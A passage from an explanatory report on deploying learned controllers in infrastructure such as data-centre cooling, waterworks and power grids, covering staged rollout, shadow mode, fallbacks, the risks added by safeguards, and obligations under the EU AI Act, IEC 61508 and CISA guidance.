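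Luo and colleagues could guarantee limits on the commands, such as a minimum water temperature setting, but not on the results, such as the temperature the water actually reached, because the results depended on a prediction that might be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a method that imitated an existing controller and corrected unsafe commands. This method broke temperature limits far less often than one that only penalised violations in training.

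Limiting each controller's authority keeps two conflicting controllers from making large swings, but it also rules out some efficient actions. A limit on each command is not enough if the controller can repeat the command, as Boeing's MCAS did. Limits can also contradict each other. Suppose one rule forbids the tank level from falling below 2 metres and another forbids changing the pump's speed by more than 10% a minute. If demand jumps when the level is 2.05 metres, there may be no action that satisfies both rules. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) shows that a simply designed set of safe actions can be empty, so designers have to keep enough in reserve that some permitted action always remains.

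### Introducing a controller in stages

In a staged rollout, a company puts a new model in charge of a small part of the system and returns to the old version if something goes wrong. This contains faults that would otherwise affect the whole system at once, as happened when Cloudflare sent its oversized file across its network. It can also expose problems that depend on scale, such as the queue of confirmation requests from Waymo's cars, while they are still small.

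Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, followed this approach in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator first let the team's learned controller run four of the cooling units in a room, then six, then all ten or eleven. Over more than 2,000 hours in total, cooling used 14% to 21% less energy relative to the servers' consumption, with no breach of the safety limits. The savings were largest when the controller ran every unit.

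Two thousand hours without a violation can rule out only a rate above about one every four weeks, by the calculation engineers use for failure-free runs. There is even less evidence on the full arrangement, because the main comparison included every unit for only one day in one room and just over two days in the other. If an interaction occurs only when all the units respond to each other, the months with four units provide little evidence about it.

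Companies can start even more cautiously with the "shadow mode" that *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes. A learned controller receives live data from a data centre and calculates commands, but the software only records them for comparison with the existing controller's. This can reveal bad commands at no risk, but not how the plant or other controllers would respond, because the commands never reach the equipment. For example, two voltage controllers that together make a line unstable would both look harmless in shadow mode.

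Rollout also takes time, and a short stage can miss a rare fault. If a fault appears once in ten years of running one unit, testing four units for a month has about a 3% chance of revealing it. Going back to the old version can also fail if engineers have since changed the plant or the format of its data.

Full deployments of learned control remain uncommon. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says deep reinforcement learning is still at an early stage in production-scale data centres. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) says learned control of industrial processes is rarely deployed because there is no established way to certify it.

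### Separating the networks

Separating the office and control networks keeps a fault or intruder in the office systems from reaching the pumps. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that plants send data out to AI systems without giving those systems permanent access to the control network. One-way transfer works well for a maintenance model that only advises, although any delay in the data makes the advice less current. It is less suitable for a learned controller, which must send commands back.

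Separating networks stops only the interactions that travel over them. An operator can still carry an error from one network to another by copying a bad forecast into the generator schedule, and two pumps on separate networks can still overfill the same tank.

### When people are the fallback

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to keep a way of returning any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control. People can improvise, for example by closing a valve by hand after the sensors have frozen, but only if the trouble develops slowly enough. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) recommends leaving tasks such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds to automatic systems, and requiring human approval for high-consequence decisions such as how to restore service. It warns that stress and too much information narrow people's attention and lead to more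 misjudgements in a crisis.

Operators can also lose the skill they need to take over. If a plant has five shifts and the learned controller hands over control once every two years, each shift will face a real handover about once a decade. Running the plant by hand for one day a month would give everyone practice and give up only about 3% of the controller's savings.

The number of staff matters as much as their skill. Suppose one operator supervises 20 automated tanks, and each tank needs ten minutes of attention an hour under manual control. The operator can run only six by hand. If the same faulty model controls all 20 and fails, the tanks need more than three operators, but only one is there. False alarms make this worse because they distract the operator before the real emergency begins.

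### Safeguards that cause accidents

Every safeguard is a new part that can interact with the others, as a newly installed safety device did at Three Mile Island. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied nuclear weapons accidents, argues that redundancy can make a system less safe in three ways. Duplicate safeguards may share a fault. People may take less care because they expect somebody else to catch a mistake. Managers may treat the added protection as permission to take more risk.

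Adding a second inspector can make a plant less safe if the two rely on each other and take less care. If one inspector misses 10% of faults, two equally careful and independent inspectors will both miss only 1%. But if each relies on the other and misses 35%, both will miss about 12%, which is more than one careful inspector would miss alone. Similarly, a waterworks that installs an overflow valve might start filling its tank closer to the top, so that a valve intended for emergencies becomes part of daily operation.

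Safeguards can also conflict. Overflow protection may close the tank's inlet while a program that protects the town's water pressure commands it to open. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that safety filters, which correct a controller's commands, can chatter, or switch rapidly on and off, and that monitors which calculate safety while the plant is running may miss deadlines on small computers.

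If the monitor reads the same level sensor as the controller, ice on that sensor can give both a false reading. Identical software carries the same kind of risk, and *GURU* (2026) cites it as the main common-cause concern about digital controls in nuclear plants. For learned components, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) favours different algorithms or types of sensor over duplicates.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Ariane 5's guidance units shut themselves down, and the rocket could not fly without them. If an overflow valve prevents one flood every 20 years but closes by mistake twice a year, it will cut off the tank's inflow 40 times for each flood it prevents. Whether the valve is worthwhile depends on how long the tank can supply the town without inflow and how much harm a flood would do. Where service has to continue, a better design first returns to conventional control and shuts down only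 if the danger remains.

The conventional fallback controller also has to be safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) simulated sea gates on the Danish west coast that keep a fjord's water level within a safe range. The learned controllers kept the level within that range in all three scenarios. The conventional baseline controller let it leave the range for hours in each scenario, and for more than a third of the time in the most common one, although by 2 cm at most. Falling back on that controller would have made the water level less safe.

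### Why a simple safeguard can still help

The answer to Sagan's objection is that a safeguard doesn't have to be as complicated as the system it protects. Foo presents a simple model in which a program's chance of working through a mission is

*R* = *e*^(−*C*/*E*),

where *C* is its complexity and *E* is the effort that engineers spend on it. Suppose a company has ten units of effort for a task of complexity 1. The last row of the table gives it a fallback with a tenth of the complexity.

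| How the company spends its effort | Chance of staying safe |
|---|---|
| One program, with all ten units | 90.5% |
| Three versions that vote, with a third of the effort each | 83.3% |
| One main program with eight units, and a simple fallback with two | 99.4% |

Voting does worse than a single program because each version gets less attention. With 100 units, voting does better, reaching 99.7% against 99.0% for the single program. The simple fallback does best at both levels. These figures assume that the programs fail independently and that a monitor catches every failure of the main program. If the monitor catches only half, the figure in the last row falls to 93.8%, which is still better than one program, but by much less.

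The fallback therefore has to be independent in practice. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that putting a fallback in a separate box does not establish that it is independent. Engineers also have to examine any shared sensors, power, processors, communications, timing and memory, and show that the monitor detects danger early enough for the fallback to act.

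A water tank can meet these conditions, as long as somebody updates the margin when the pumps change. The danger shows up in one measurement, a float switch can be independent of the model, and closing a valve is simple. A driverless car approaching a closed freeway is a much harder case, because a monitor recognising cones and signs would need much the same learned vision as the car. A list of closures from the road authority would be a simpler and more independent check, but only if road crews kept it up to date.

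## What do safety rules ask of operators who add machine learning?

The overflow valve in the tank example stopped working because nobody recalculated its margin after the company connected a second pump. The calculation is easy, so whether anyone does it depends largely on whether a rule or contract makes somebody responsible for it. Some rules require an assessment of the whole plant with the AI component installed. Others cover only the component, so they can miss an interaction failure. So far, the main binding law on AI mostly covers the component, and the rules that cover the whole plant are mostly voluntary or not specific to machine learning.

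### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, CISA and ASD’s ACSC published guidance on AI in operational technology with seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff accordingly.
- Consider how the plant would use AI, and whether an established product would do the job.
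- Set up governance and testing, with clear roles for everyone involved.
- Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The guidance warns that adding AI usually makes the overall system more complex, and that tighter coupling between actions raises the risk of cascading failure. Complexity and tight coupling are the two properties in Perrow's theory. The guidance also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI can invent plausible but false information.

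Much of the advice concerns the combined system. Operators should revise their safety procedures to include the new ways the whole plant can fail. They should also list their AI components and everything that relies on them. Such a list would reveal cases like that of the maintenance planners who used a demand forecast without its owners' knowledge. In a fictional example about a model that predicts generator failures, one requirement limits data collection to 80% of the network's capacity, and testing the model's accuracy would not reveal an overloaded network.

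But every action under the guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. The guidance also sets no standard that a combined system has to meet, so two operators could both follow it and do very different amounts of testing.

### What the EU counts as a safety component

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. In infrastructure, these are systems meant to serve as safety components in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

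The amended AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A system used only to improve performance or efficiency does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "safety component" narrowly for infrastructure. The term covers an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, but not an AI system that forecasts electricity demand, because other equipment handles the core safety functions. The draft also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances. According to the draft, a malfunction could mislead market players and affect the grid's stability,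 but the link to possible harm is too indirect.

Many interaction failures arise through indirect links like this one. In the worked example of a small grid, a more accurate forecast tripled the hours of shortage because nobody had adjusted the reserve margin. The draft would not classify that forecast as high-risk. The wider definition might exclude it too, because it did not fail or malfunction in the ordinary sense.

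Under the draft, the European Commission would classify several AI systems that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system. An authority could then examine a learned forecast together with a learned scheduler, but the principle would not cover a fixed reserve margin, because that isn't an AI system.

The draft would also limit the infrastructure category to operators that an EU country has officially identified as critical. Two waterworks using the same controller could therefore face different rules if only one had been identified as critical.

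The Commission published the draft guidelines in May, before the amendment, and the final version may be broader. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the test based on the consequences of failure can include systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. The guidelines will not be binding. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

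### What the Act requires, and when

The Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and test it before sale. It must document how the system interacts with other hardware and software, and make it as resilient as possible to errors that arise from those interactions. The provider must also consider some interactions with other AI systems, which the Act includes under "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

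These duties require much more than accuracy testing, but they apply to the AI system, not the finished plant. The provider must address only risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. For example, if a waterworks has no flow meter, the provider could recommend one in the instructions, but the Act does not require the provider to check that anyone installed it.

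Providers of infrastructure systems also carry out the formal assessment without an outside body. National authorities remain responsible for enforcement, according to the law firm Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Operators must report serious incidents, but for infrastructure the Act defines these as disruptions that are both serious and irreversible. An outage of a few hours would probably not qualify unless it also caused a death, serious injury, or serious damage to property or the environment. Authorities might therefore not hear about smaller interaction failures that could be early signs of a larger one.

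None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment came into force six days earlier. The amendment postponed the requirements for infrastructure systems to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are ready.

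Systems already in service on that date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private water company could install a learned controller in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting the requirements.

### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly, such as a switch that closes a valve before a tank overflows. The main international standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and its second edition dates from 2010. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but many industries have based their own standards on it.

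IEC 61508 comes closer than the AI Act to requiring an assessment of the combined system. Engineers first identify the hazards of the whole installation, including its ordinary control system. They then decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and check the installed safety system against those requirements.

The standard also limits how much engineers can rely on an ordinary controller. If they assume that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), they have to treat it as a safety system and meet the standard's full requirements. This rule suits learned components, because a waterworks can rely on a separate float switch and valve instead of establishing how often its learned pump controller fails. But engineers still have to know about each hazard, such as a second pump.

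Newer documents deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods rather than imposing requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The float switch arrangement is an example of the second.

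A more detailed series, TS 22440, is in development. ISO/IEC (2024) registered the first part, on requirements, in May 2024. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC (2026) closed a round of comments on 11 April 2026. For now, operators have limited guidance on applying general AI standards to a plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that current international AI standards are mostly suited to office computing.

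### NIST and the sector regulators

The joint guidance refers operators to NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and covers every industry. Organisations that follow it establish how and where they will use an AI system before they measure its risks. This gives them a reason to consider the surrounding plant, but each organisation decides how much of it to include.

Sector regulators can instead set binding rules for how a whole system behaves, whether or not it contains AI. California's April 2026 rules for driverless cars do this by setting a time limit for answering emergency workers. A company cannot meet that limit with a better driving model alone, because it also needs enough staff.

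In July 2026, the US energy regulator ordered NERC to develop standards for computing loads. These will address how data centres and the grid affect each other, but they concern data centres as customers and do not cover the models that help run the grid.

The EU's draft guidelines exclude AI in the nuclear parts of power stations from the infrastructure category, because separate laws cover nuclear safety. For trains, cars and drones, the AI Act leaves most of the detail to each sector's own laws.

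### Who answers for the interaction?

In one scenario from the hazard analysis of the waterworks, the learned controller ordered the pump to start, and a separate power-saving program blocked the order. Suppose the vendor certifies the controller, an integrator certifies the power-saving program, and the waterworks certifies that its staff follow the instructions. The tank could still run dry even if all three certificates were correct.

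Under the AI Act, the vendor is the controller's "provider" and the waterworks is its "deployer". If the controller counts as high-risk, the waterworks must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the controller and monitor how it works. It must also stop using the controller and alert the vendor and the authorities if it has reason to think the controller is dangerous.

The integrator becomes a provider under the Act if it puts its own name on the controller, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Connecting the two programs is not enough by itself. The Act also requires a provider to make written agreements with the suppliers of parts used in its system, but these need not cover the power-saving program, because it uses fixed rules and runs beside the controller rather than inside it. Nobody in this arrangement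 has a clear duty under the Act to test the two programs together.

In practice, the waterworks is the only party that can see the whole plant, and the one customers will blame. But it may not know enough about the controller to foresee the conflict. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contracts that require vendors to explain what AI their products contain, warn customers if they learn that the AI can give bad advice, and let operators switch AI features off.

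An operator could go further and require one company by contract to test both programs together and retest them whenever either changes. A large utility can probably insist on this, but a small waterworks buying a standard product may have to accept whatever terms the vendor offers.

### Does retraining require a new assessment?

Under the AI Act, a provider must repeat its assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the AI system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The table applies this rule to the waterworks, assuming that its controller is high-risk.

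| Change | Does the Act require a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the controller every month, as the original assessment planned | No |
| The vendor makes an unplanned change that affects compliance | Yes |
| The waterworks makes such a change itself | Yes, and the waterworks takes over the provider's duties |
| The waterworks connects a second pump | Not usually, because the AI system has not changed |
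| The integrator rewrites the power-saving program | Not usually, for the same reason |

The last two changes could matter under the Act if the vendor had specified the controller only for plants with one pump or without a power limit, since the Act counts conditions of use as part of a system's purpose. Otherwise, the waterworks has to notice any trouble through its own monitoring. IEC 61508 handles these changes better because it treats a modification of the protected equipment as a reason to review the safety analysis.

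Exempting planned retraining may be risky because retraining can change a model a great deal, but a strict rule could also be unsafe. If each new version needed three months of approval, a controller would always run on data at least three months old, even after a new factory had changed the demand for water.

A reasonable compromise is to approve the retraining procedure once, provided it includes tests of the whole plant. Each new version would have to handle simulations of the frozen level sensor, the blocked pump and any past incidents before it went into service. The Act allows for this, because it requires providers to document planned changes and explain how the system will continue to comply.

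In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguished "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. A fixed model is easier to assess, but someone still has to decide when it is out of date.

### Should regulators act before AI is embedded?

In their Carnegie paper of 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues argue that the US should act now, before mistakes become too difficult and expensive to correct. They compare the spread of AI with utilities' move in the 1990s to connect their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to replace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong.

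The history of solar inverters supports their point, since widespread losses of solar power continued for years after the Blue Cut Fire. Early action is more important because the EU exempts systems already in service, so a late rule may not apply to the first systems operators install.

The comparison with the internet doesn't show how detailed the first rules should be. Many AI tools for microgrids are not yet commercially mature, so regulators have little experience of how they fail and could easily set the wrong technical limits if they wrote detailed ones. Requiring operators to keep a list of dependencies, report incidents and maintain a way to return to conventional control would be useful however the tools fail.

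An alternative is to rely on each sector's existing rules. A requirement to keep water pressure above a minimum applies to a learned controller, a conventional one and a person turning a valve. It also covers the combined system automatically, and the regulator already knows the plants. The EU has partly accepted this argument for products such as lifts and pressure equipment. The amended AI Act lets the Commission limit some AI requirements where product-safety law already protects people at least as well.

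But sector rules often address an interaction only after it has caused trouble. California set its response times after the San Francisco blackout, and the order on computing loads followed several sudden losses of demand in Virginia. Existing rules can also contribute to failures, as when manufacturers misread NERC's standard and set their inverters to disconnect immediately. A rule about results works best when failures are small and frequent enough to learn from, and protects poorly against a rare disaster because the first violation may be the disaster.

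Heavy approval requirements can also do harm, especially where the new technology is safer. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If these figures are right, a rule that kept such a fleet from driving 100 million miles would fail to prevent about 310 injury crashes. By contrast, delaying a learned cooling controller that saves 10% of a building's energy would mainly cost money.

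Regulators could ask for less where a component has a good safety record or an independent safeguard. The European Commission takes a step toward this by telling assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Lighter requirements would reward companies for installing safeguards, but regulators should check that a backup is independent before relaxing the rules because of it.
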